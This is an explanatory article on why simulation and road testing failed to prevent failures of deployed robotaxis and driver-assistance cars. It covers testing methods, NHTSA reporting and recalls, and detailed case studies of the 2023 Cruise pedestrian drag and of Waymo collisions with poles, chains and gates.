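# Failures of deployed automated vehicles that simulation and other pre-release testing did not prevent

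## How automated vehicles are tested before release and how their failures become public

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which software does part or all of the driving. Most people in the United States encounter them as either robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, or privately owned cars with driver assistance, in which software steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Developers test both in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads before release, but both have still failed in service. Robotaxis have dragged a pedestrian after a crash, driven past stopped school buses and entered floodwater, and cars with driver assistance have hit trucks crossing their path.

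### Automated driving and driver assistance

The legal distinction between driver assistance and automated driving depends on whether a person must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, defines both in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). Driver assistance helps with steering, braking and acceleration while a human driver stays engaged throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can together do the whole driving task, even if only within set limits. The order uses the engineering society SAE's scale. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and of the two, only Level 2 steers and controls speed at the same time. Levels 3 to 5 are ADS. A Level 3 system may hand control back to a person who must be ready for it, a Level 4 system needs no such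 person within its limits, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Robotaxis are Level 4. Their operating limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the developer approves the system to drive.

NHTSA notes on its crash data page that some companies had reported driver assistance systems as ADS, and vice versa, so older counts for either category may include crashes that belong in the other.

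The software in an automated vehicle usually works in four stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and road markings. Prediction estimates where each road user will go next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking. An error in an early stage can affect the later ones. If perception misses a pedestrian, for example, planning will not make the car brake for that person. Planning may also choose the wrong manoeuvre even when perception is correct. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes some newer designs that replace part or all of this sequence with a single learned model. In these designs, it is harder to tell which step failed.

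### Scenarios and pass criteria

Engineers test automated vehicles on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, and these settings differ mainly in how much the engineers control, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025). They have the least control on public roads, where the car follows a route through real traffic with a safety driver ready to take over, and they cannot choose which situations arise. On a closed track, they can stage a situation and repeat it. Simulation gives them the most freedom because they can set the weather, build custom maps and stage crashes without hurting anyone, but the software encounters only models of real conditions.

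The simplest simulated test replays recorded sensor data through the car's software. This shows what the car would have detected, but not what would have happened if it had braked. In a closed-loop test, braking changes the car's position and therefore what its sensors receive next. Engineers can connect the vehicle's real computer to a closed-loop simulation, or have a real car on a track react to virtual pedestrians.

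Engineers run scenarios, which are descriptions of a traffic situation that include the road, objects, other road users and their movements. Li and colleagues divide a scenario into a static part, which contains the map and its signs, and a dynamic part, which gives the position and speed of everything that moves at each step.

In one example scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The static part fixes the lane width and the van's size and position at the kerb. The dynamic part sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed and the gap between them when the pedestrian comes into view. Light and road grip can also be varied. If the car travels at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it covers 5.6 metres before braking and 10.4 metres while braking, 16 in all. If the gap is 20 metres, the car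 stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian, but if it is 12 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 15 mph unless it had already slowed for the van. Testing ten values for each of five parameters would take 100,000 runs of this one scenario.

A pass criterion then decides whether the vehicle behaved correctly in each run. Li and colleagues call the part of the test that applies it the Oracle, which checks the recorded states against a rule and returns "pass" or "fail". In the van scenario, the obvious rule is "no contact", but a car also passes under that rule if it drives by at full speed a moment before the pedestrian reaches its lane. Li and colleagues call this false acceptance. Their example is a car that crosses a junction on a green light without changing speed, where the result doesn't show whether the driving was careful or reckless. A stricter rule would require the car to slow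 whenever a van hides the kerb. Tests can also wrongly fail a car. If the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead, the car reaches them before its brakes act, so a "fail" is little evidence of bad driving unless the rule required the car to slow beforehand.

Testers cannot run every combination of conditions, so they try some and assume the car would pass the rest. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 17 metres ought to stop for one at 25. Li and colleagues checked eight openly available autopilots for this kind of consistency and found that most lacked it. The result may not apply to commercial robotaxis, whose software outsiders cannot test in this way, but it weakens the assumption that a car that passes a sample of tests would also pass the cases in between.

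The simulator itself can also be wrong. If the real street is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 21 metres to stop, and the run in which it stopped with 4 metres to spare in a dry simulation ends in a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues call such misleading passes "false confidence", and simulated failures that do not recur in reality "false alarms". Their survey covers 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulated and real tests, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these studies, 76% propose ways to narrow the gap, mostly by making traffic, scenery and sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies report more than one type of measurement, out of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The evidence is therefore incomplete, because a more realistic camera image does not by itself show that the simulated and real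 cars would both pass or both fail a test. The survey covers published research, and company simulators may be better or worse than its findings suggest.

### Five explanations for a missed failure

When a vehicle passes its tests and then fails on the road, the reason usually falls under one or more of these headings:

- Missing scenario: the situation was not in the test set. The team tested adults walking out from behind the van, but never a child on a scooter.
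- Wrong pass criterion: the team tested the situation, but the wrong behaviour counted as acceptable. The car missed the pedestrian by a hand's breadth at full speed, and the rule asked only for no contact.
- Inaccurate model: the team simulated the situation, but sensors, surfaces or other road users behaved unlike the real ones. The simulated tyres gripped a wet street as if it were dry.
- Regression: a software change broke behaviour that worked before. An update that cured needless braking beside parked vans also delayed braking for people behind them.
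- Misjudged frequency: the team knew of the situation but thought it too rare to need handling. Somebody had raised the case of a mechanic sliding out from under the van, and the team left it for later.

The headings overlap. For example, a regression reaches the public only if the tests run after the change lack the right scenario or use pass criteria that are too lenient. But the problems under each heading need different fixes, since adding more pedestrians to the test set doesn't help if the pass criteria are wrong.

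### How many miles a test needs

Driving on public roads can expose situations that nobody thought to simulate, but showing that a failure is rare takes many miles. If a certain kind of failure happens at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* equals −ln(0.05), or about 3. So if no such failures occur in *n* miles, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. To show a rate below one in 10 million miles at that confidence level, a fleet needs to drive about 30 million miles without a failure of that kind.

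The international standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula to determine when a road test may stop, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). A single event during the test invalidates the result. A test that allows for one event from the start needs about 47 million miles to establish the same bound. A team that planned for none cannot simply keep driving until the results improve, because extending the test raises the chance of passing an unsafe system.

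*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. Smith (2018) quoted their worked example in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. To show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure, which would take a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years.

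Fleets have since grown and now accumulate miles quickly, but they do so after release. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the published totals of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company: 170.7 million miles without a driver by December 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would occur about three times in two months, but it would probably never occur in a test programme of a few million miles.

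The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that miles are independent. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) names software updates and changing environments as reasons these assumptions may not hold. Waymo's crash reports alone list three software versions. Strictly, a record without failures under one version bounds the failure rate only for that version on the roads where it drove.

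### How failures become public

Crash reports are the most regular source of public information about these failures. NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, as amended, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. The company has five days to report if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag deploys, or if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems (ADS), the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck something. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept these terms and estimated that it would receive reports of about 5,400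 ADS crashes and 3,700 driver assistance crashes a year.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require a company to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The agency declined to require reports of near-misses because of the burden on companies. It also does not collect mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Companies may ask to keep confidential three items that would help an outsider work out why testing missed a failure: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened.

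States also keep their own records, and California keeps the most. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages of permits: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A developer of ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles in each test phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less than about once in 17,000 miles, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. California is nonetheless the only state to require a fixed number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Since July 2026, police there can issue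 a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. These notices record failures that cause no collision, which the federal order does not cover. The new rules also require data on mileage, hard braking and stranded vehicles, and set training standards for remote assistance staff, who give a driverless vehicle information or suggest a path from a distance. The DMV can restrict where a fleet drives, how fast, or in what weather. In 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

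NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes how federal investigations proceed. Staff first screen complaints, crash reports and news for a possible defect and weigh its severity against its frequency. If the evidence is strong enough, they open a preliminary evaluation and send the manufacturer technical questions. An engineering analysis may follow, with further questions and sometimes the agency's own tests. Most cases end when the manufacturer files a recall, though NHTSA can order one. A recall query is a separate investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation or recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis. An audit by the transportation department's inspector general, DOT OIG, found that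 the defects office missed its time targets and was late in putting investigation files online.

A software recall usually means updating the vehicles, not taking them off the road. The manufacturer may send new code over the air or install it at a service centre, and a recalled robotaxi fleet can keep carrying passengers.

The recall begins with a Part 573 report, in which the manufacturer describes a safety defect, its chronology and its remedy to NHTSA. The report is due within five working days of the manufacturer determining that the defect exists. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires test results only when a vehicle violates a federal safety standard, and no such standard yet governs how an ADS must drive. The only step towards one in the federal strategy of September 2026 is a promised first notice, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts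 New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Manufacturers therefore report failures of driving software as defects, and must list the events that led to their determination, such as field reports and warranty claims. They need not state which scenarios they had simulated or what counted as a pass, and they seldom do. Their answers to NHTSA's questions may contain more, but the public sees these only after the agency has removed confidential business information. In most cases, then, outsiders must infer which of the five explanations applies from how the vehicle failed and what the company changed afterwards.

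## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was injured but survived.

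The public record of this crash is unusually detailed. In January 2024, Cruise filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with the California Public Utilities Commission, with a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent appended (Cruise, 2024). Exponent inspected the car and went through its recorded data frame by frame, but relied on material from Cruise and did not assess the company's safety processes. Cruise also blacked out many passages, including most of the section on what the car did after the impact. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objected that the redactions hid even the number of cameras on the car, and noted Exponent's reputation for working with defendants. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two documents' timelines and drew his own conclusions. He recommends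 assuming that both documents present Cruise in the most favourable light.

### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both set off across Market Street. A pedestrian, whom the robotaxi's software had tracked correctly for half a minute, stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her and carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, swerving left and then right, before she fell into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

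The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. Its data come from Exponent and from Koopman, who read some of the early speeds off Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
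| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and from here on detects her only intermittently | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet before the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
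| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

When the car made its final stop, its software had not recognised that the pedestrian was underneath. Her body was obstructing the left rear wheel, which had turned by a different amount from the others. The software responded by putting the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a malfunction, which made it stop. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, the car could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

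### The errors that led to the drag

Cruise's software predicted each road user's path and checked whether it crossed the robotaxi's own, but did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. By Koopman's timeline, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them from 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, but the planning software did not use this. When the Nissan struck her one lane away, in view of the robotaxi's cameras, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

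The software then lost track of the pedestrian. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, it was classifying and tracking her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The car began braking because the software had detected something in the road ahead. Losing her position affected what the car did after the crash, but Exponent found that losing the label "pedestrian" did not, because Cruise's post-collision software treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person.

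The car's collision detection system estimated which side of the car had been hit, partly from where the software had been tracking objects just before impact. At that range, only one of the pedestrian's legs was in the lidar sensors' view, raised and bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, although the front bumper had hit her.

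That classification determined the car's response. The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a possible person. It ranked a side collision as less severe and ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Cruise intended this maneuver to get a car out of moving traffic after a minor collision and into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

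The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane to its right, so even an outermost lane stop should have left it where it was. But its map, which records what each lane and line on the road is for, mislabelled the outer edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

The car's last error was to move again without determining what it had hit. It set off one-twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to intervene. Remote assistance staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. According to Cruise's interview notes, one of them said they saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person to confirm it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs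 only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

No single error would have caused the dragging. The software would have ordered an emergency stop, despite the wrong map label, if it had recognized that the pedestrian was in front of the car. If the map had been right, the car would already have met the requirements for an outermost lane stop and would not have moved, even with the collision misclassified. Neither error would have set the car in motion if Cruise had designed it to stay still after hitting what might be a person until someone had checked the scene.

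Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, and Cruise described the map error as "not a leading cause". But Exponent's description of the outermost lane stop implies that the car would not have moved without both errors. In a later filing with NHTSA, Cruise described a remedy that changed the collision detection software, and it did not mention the map.

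Testing one component at a time can easily miss a combination like this. A wrongly labelled lane edge is harmless on most trips and at worst makes the car pull over further than it needs to, while mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact does no harm if the car then stays put. Engineers who found either error alone could reasonably have ranked it as minor. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman sees this as showing why developers must also look for functional insufficiencies, the ISO 21448 standard's term for cases in which a system works as built but cannot cope with the situation.

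### What a careful driver would have done

Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman agrees with Exponent about the seconds after the impact but disagrees about the seconds before it.

Exponent assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop from the robotaxi's speed. A driver who responded to the Nissan's collision would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop but had only 2.9. A driver who responded only when the pedestrian landed in the lane would have had only 0.78 seconds, less than the 1.1 to 1.6 seconds people need even for a hazard they expect. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It acknowledged that some drivers would have seen the first collision and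 braked or swerved, while others might have missed it because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

The margin is narrower than these calculations suggest, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if its software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. If the same deadline applied to a human driver, anyone who braked within about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian would have avoided her. Only the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have braked that soon, so its conclusion holds for most drivers but not all.

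The robotaxi's late braking is harder to excuse. The car could have met the deadline by requesting braking the instant the pedestrian landed, or by responding to the Nissan's collision with her 2.1 seconds earlier. It requested braking about half a second after she landed. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline. Koopman correctly concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time, but in practice it would have had to brake in response to a collision in the next lane.

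Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It did so because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's traffic rules, which require a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed or take other action as necessary. This is open to argument, since the rule allows for other action and she did clear the lane in time. Still, a slower car would have had more room to stop when she came back into its path.

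He also objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts the acceleration because a computer can predict when the lane will be clear, then excuses the late braking because a human could not have reacted faster. The industry promotes robotaxis largely on their better sensors and faster reactions, so being no worse than a surprised human is a weak defence of the braking. The comparison does not excuse the drag, because Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have remained stopped.

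### How often it could happen again

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case", according to Quinn Emanuel.

Cruise then spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations to find out whether the fault could cause another such collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the Part 573 report for recall 23E-086 of 950 driverless systems, estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise later specified that this estimate applied to the software before the update.

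How rare that is in practice depends on how far the fleet drives. By late October 2023, it had covered up to 5 million driverless miles, according to GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024). With one such collision every *M* miles on average, the chance of at least one in *n* miles is 1 − e^(−*n*/*M*). With *n* at 5 million, the two ends of Cruise's range give:

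- one every 10 million miles: 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%
- one every 100 million miles: 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%

The mileage figure is approximate. According to state data reported by Claims Journal (2024), driverless cars covered nearly 3.3 million miles in California in 2023, and Cruise's cars drove 63% of them. Cruise's 2.1 million miles alone would give chances of 19% and 2%.

The risk would have grown with the fleet. Cruise was driving more than a million driverless miles a month, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles*. At exactly a million miles a month, the chance of at least one more such collision within a year would have been 70% at the highest rate in the range and 11% at the lowest. Those rates would have meant an average of one collision about every ten months and one about every eight years, respectively.

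One such crash in 5 million miles is weak evidence of the true rate. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with anything from about one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. Cruise's narrower range must therefore depend mainly on its simulations and data review, and Cruise did not explain the method in the filing. Road testing could not have established the rate beforehand either. By the rule of three, the fleet would have had to drive 30 million miles without such a collision, six times as far as it had driven, to show even that the rate was below one in 10 million miles.

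Even if the rare end of the range is right, calling the crash an edge case is a poor reason to leave such situations untested, because a system can have many rare defects at once. If it had 20 unrelated defects, each causing a serious collision every 100 million miles on average, together they would cause one every 5 million miles. The fleet would then have a 63% chance of at least one such collision in its first 5 million miles.

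### What a test would have needed to contain

Neither the recall filing nor the public version of Exponent's analysis describes what Cruise had simulated before the crash, but the documents suggest that some explanations are more likely than others.

Cruise recalled driverless software dating from October 2021 to October 2023 and estimated that all of it had the defect, so a recent update probably did not introduce the problem.

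Testing most likely failed to prevent this because the scenario was missing from the tests, and Cruise probably also misjudged how often such events happen. After the California DMV asked whether the robotaxi should have anticipated the Nissan's collision, Cruise employees dismissed the idea in internal messages as an "insane hypothetical". The messages suggest that people at Cruise regarded such a sequence as too far-fetched to plan for, but they do not prove what the test set contained, since they were written after the crash and concerned the moments before the impact.

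Cruise had simulation tools that could address the question, and it ran extensive simulations of comparable circumstances within three weeks of the crash. On the morning after the crash, however, Vogt proposed simulating what the robotaxi would have done in the Nissan's place, according to messages in the Quinn Emanuel report. West replied that it would probably have stopped and never hit the pedestrian. That simulation could have supported Cruise's argument that the human driver was to blame, but it could not have shown why the robotaxi moved again.

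A test could expose the error only if it continued after a collision with a person under the car. Many pedestrian safety tests check only whether the car avoids contact. If a run ends as a failure when the bumper touches the pedestrian, engineers learn nothing about what the car does in the next ten seconds. In this crash, the car started moving again less than two seconds after the impact.

Engineers could have placed a dummy beneath a stationary car, on a closed track or in simulation, and checked whether the car drove away, without reproducing the Nissan's collision. The sequence of events on 2 October was very unusual, but a person can end up under a car in more ordinary ways, for example by falling off a bicycle in front of it.

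This simple test would have shown whether the car could detect a person underneath. Finding the side-collision error would have taken a more detailed simulation, with people lying, crouching or tumbling at different points along the bumper. The simulated lidar would also have had to stop detecting them close to the car, as the real sensors did. With an upright pedestrian in full view, the software might have classified the impact correctly and passed the test. Engineers would also have had to add deliberate errors to the map. Koopman argues that a system must tolerate mapping errors because they are inevitable.

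A test's pass criterion matters as much as its scenario. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after a minor collision. If a test had checked only whether the car left the traffic lane and stopped safely, dragging someone to the kerb could have counted as a pass. Koopman proposes a stricter condition, that the car must not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it. The principle was not controversial. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, someone in Cruise's meeting with NHTSA the day after the crash remarked that moving was the last thing to do with a pedestrian under the car, though participants disagreed about who had said it.

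A stopped robotaxi can block traffic or get in the way of fire crews, as Cruise's cars had already done. Koopman suggests that criticism of those blockages may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly after a collision. But remote assistance staff were connected within five seconds here, so the car could have waited for their approval with very little delay to traffic.

### Disclosure, suspension and closure

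Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the drag by the morning after the crash. In meetings with NHTSA and the California DMV that day, staff tried to play a full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the drag themselves. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Its first two written reports under NHTSA's crash reporting order also left out the drag, the failure that testing had missed. Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Smith concluded that the company misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

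The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Its order cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise then halted driverless operations in all its cities. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

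NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three with injuries, and the car had taken avoiding action in all five. NHTSA closed the investigation because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The recall did not cover how the cars approached pedestrians before a collision, and nobody could check whether the fix worked on public roads, because Cruise's driving systems were no longer on them.

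## Collisions with poles, gates, chains and other fixed obstacles

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over to pick up a passenger. As in the Cruise crash, a software fault combined with a problem in the map, but nobody was hurt and the pole was in plain view. The car was travelling at 8 mph, in clear weather shortly before noon and within its operating limits, according to Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, *Report 30270-7794* (2024). With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier van scenario, a car can stop from that speed in less than 3 metres.

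### How the software could detect a pole and still hit it

Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold before a car could hit a pole or a similar permanent object:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
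3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Driving software needs such an estimate because cars often encounter things they can safely touch, such as plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and braking hard for all of them would risk a rear-end collision. If the pole's score was low, the software could detect the pole and still plan a path through it.

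On most streets, the map would have prevented the collision anyway. Utility poles usually stand behind a kerb, and a car that treats the kerb as a hard edge stays away from the pole regardless of the pole's damage score. In the Phoenix alley, the poles were at street level, inside yellow lines, according to The Drive. A car driving straight down the middle would have missed them, but this one moved to the side to stop.

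A Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Koopman, in *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), denies that the map was wrong. He argues that the whole surface of the alley is drivable except where a pole stands, so adding an edge to the map is only a workaround. The recall filing gives some support to the company's account, because Waymo wrote that the new edges would ensure that the map met its specifications, which implies that the old map did not. Koopman is still right about the more important fault, because a car that has detected a pole in front of it should not need a map to avoid it.

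He also believes that the software had correctly identified the object as a utility pole, and that every utility pole received the low score. He speculates that somebody had set one attribute wrongly for the whole class. However, Waymo's filing lists the score as a separate condition, which the company would have had little reason to do if every pole always scored low. The score may therefore have varied with how each pole appeared to the sensors.

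Koopman asks how such a fault got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo did not describe its earlier tests in the filing, so the entry for the cause is "NR" (not reported). Judging by the four conditions, the most likely explanation is a missing test scenario. The software would have passed a test with a pole behind a kerb or a drive down the middle of an alley. Only a test that combined a stop at the side of the road with an unprotected pole would have exposed the fault. An inaccurate model is also possible. If engineers tested the planning software with a ready-made list of objects in which every pole counted as solid, they would have bypassed the perception software that assigned the low score.

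The fault is less likely to be a regression, because the recalled software and maps date back to March 2022. Waymo began installing corrected software on 29 May, eight days after the crash, and had updated the software and map in all affected cars by 6 June, four days before it filed the recall. This suggests the fault was easy to reproduce and correct once the company knew about it.

### NHTSA's investigation

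NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. On 13 May 2024, it had opened a preliminary evaluation of the company's fifth-generation driving system, which it estimated was in 444 vehicles. The evaluation began with 22 reports, 17 of them collisions and none involving an injury. The cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. In the other incidents, which the agency found in public sources, cars had, for example, driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. The agency set out to examine how the system responded to traffic control devices and how well it avoided stationary objects and "semi-stationary" ones, such as gates and chains.

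Ten days later, NHTSA added nine more reports, including the pole crash. It wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". It also noted that some of the incidents had happened near pedestrians and other road users.

NHTSA sent its next letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), on 11 June, the day after Waymo filed the pole recall. The agency asked Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to these behaviours, including the criteria the company used to judge safety. It also asked how Waymo made sure that its cars were authorised to enter gated and private properties, and how the company handled traffic control devices that were moved after it mapped an area. In the letter, NHTSA counted gates and chains as traffic control devices wherever they control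 traffic on private property open to the cars, so a robotaxi that drives into a chain across the entrance to such a car park has also disobeyed a traffic control device.

Full answers to these questions would show whether Waymo had left chains and gates out of its tests or had tested them with the wrong pass criteria.

### The recall over chains and gates

Waymo's second recall covered 1,212 vehicles that had run software released before 7 November 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) reports 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of them in its questions to Waymo, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine during the investigation.

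| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2022 | First of the seven collisions that NHTSA cited |
| 28 February 2024 | First of the nine further collisions |
| 25 April 2024 | Last of the seven |
| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo releases the corrected software |
| 11 December 2024 | Last of the nine |
| 26 December 2024 | The whole fleet has the corrected software |
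| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 May 2025 | Waymo files the recall |

The fix had therefore been in every affected car for four and a half months before Waymo filed the recall, and in some cars for six. The last collision happened while Waymo was still installing the new software, and the filing does not specify which version that car was running.

Waymo wrote that it had identified chains and gates as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes before NHTSA's investigation began, and that it was already updating its software. It kept its cars on the road while it worked on a fix, which may have seemed reasonable because the collisions happened at low speeds and injured no one. A scenario missing from its tests therefore cannot explain the later collisions. Waymo did not say when it first recognised the problem, so its tests may still have lacked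 such barriers before the first collision in 2022.

Waymo's crash reports describe some of the collisions on NHTSA's list. In March 2023, a car leaving a San Francisco parking lot at 2 mph hit a chain strung between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the tension pulled the sign down (*Report 30270-5318*, 2023). That November, a car going 2 mph in mid-morning hit a chain that closed off part of a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona (*Report 30270-6838*, 2023). *Report 30270-7729* (2024) describes a similar collision at 4 mph in Santa Monica, California, late one evening in April 2024.

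Gates can pose a different problem because they move. In January 2024, a car tried to enter an apartment complex in Scottsdale, Arizona, as an automatic gate was closing, and the gate struck the car's rear corner, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-7058* (2024). The front of the car had already passed the gate, so the car may have had difficulty predicting the gate's movement. A test with a stationary gate would not have revealed this.

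### Why thin and see-through objects are difficult

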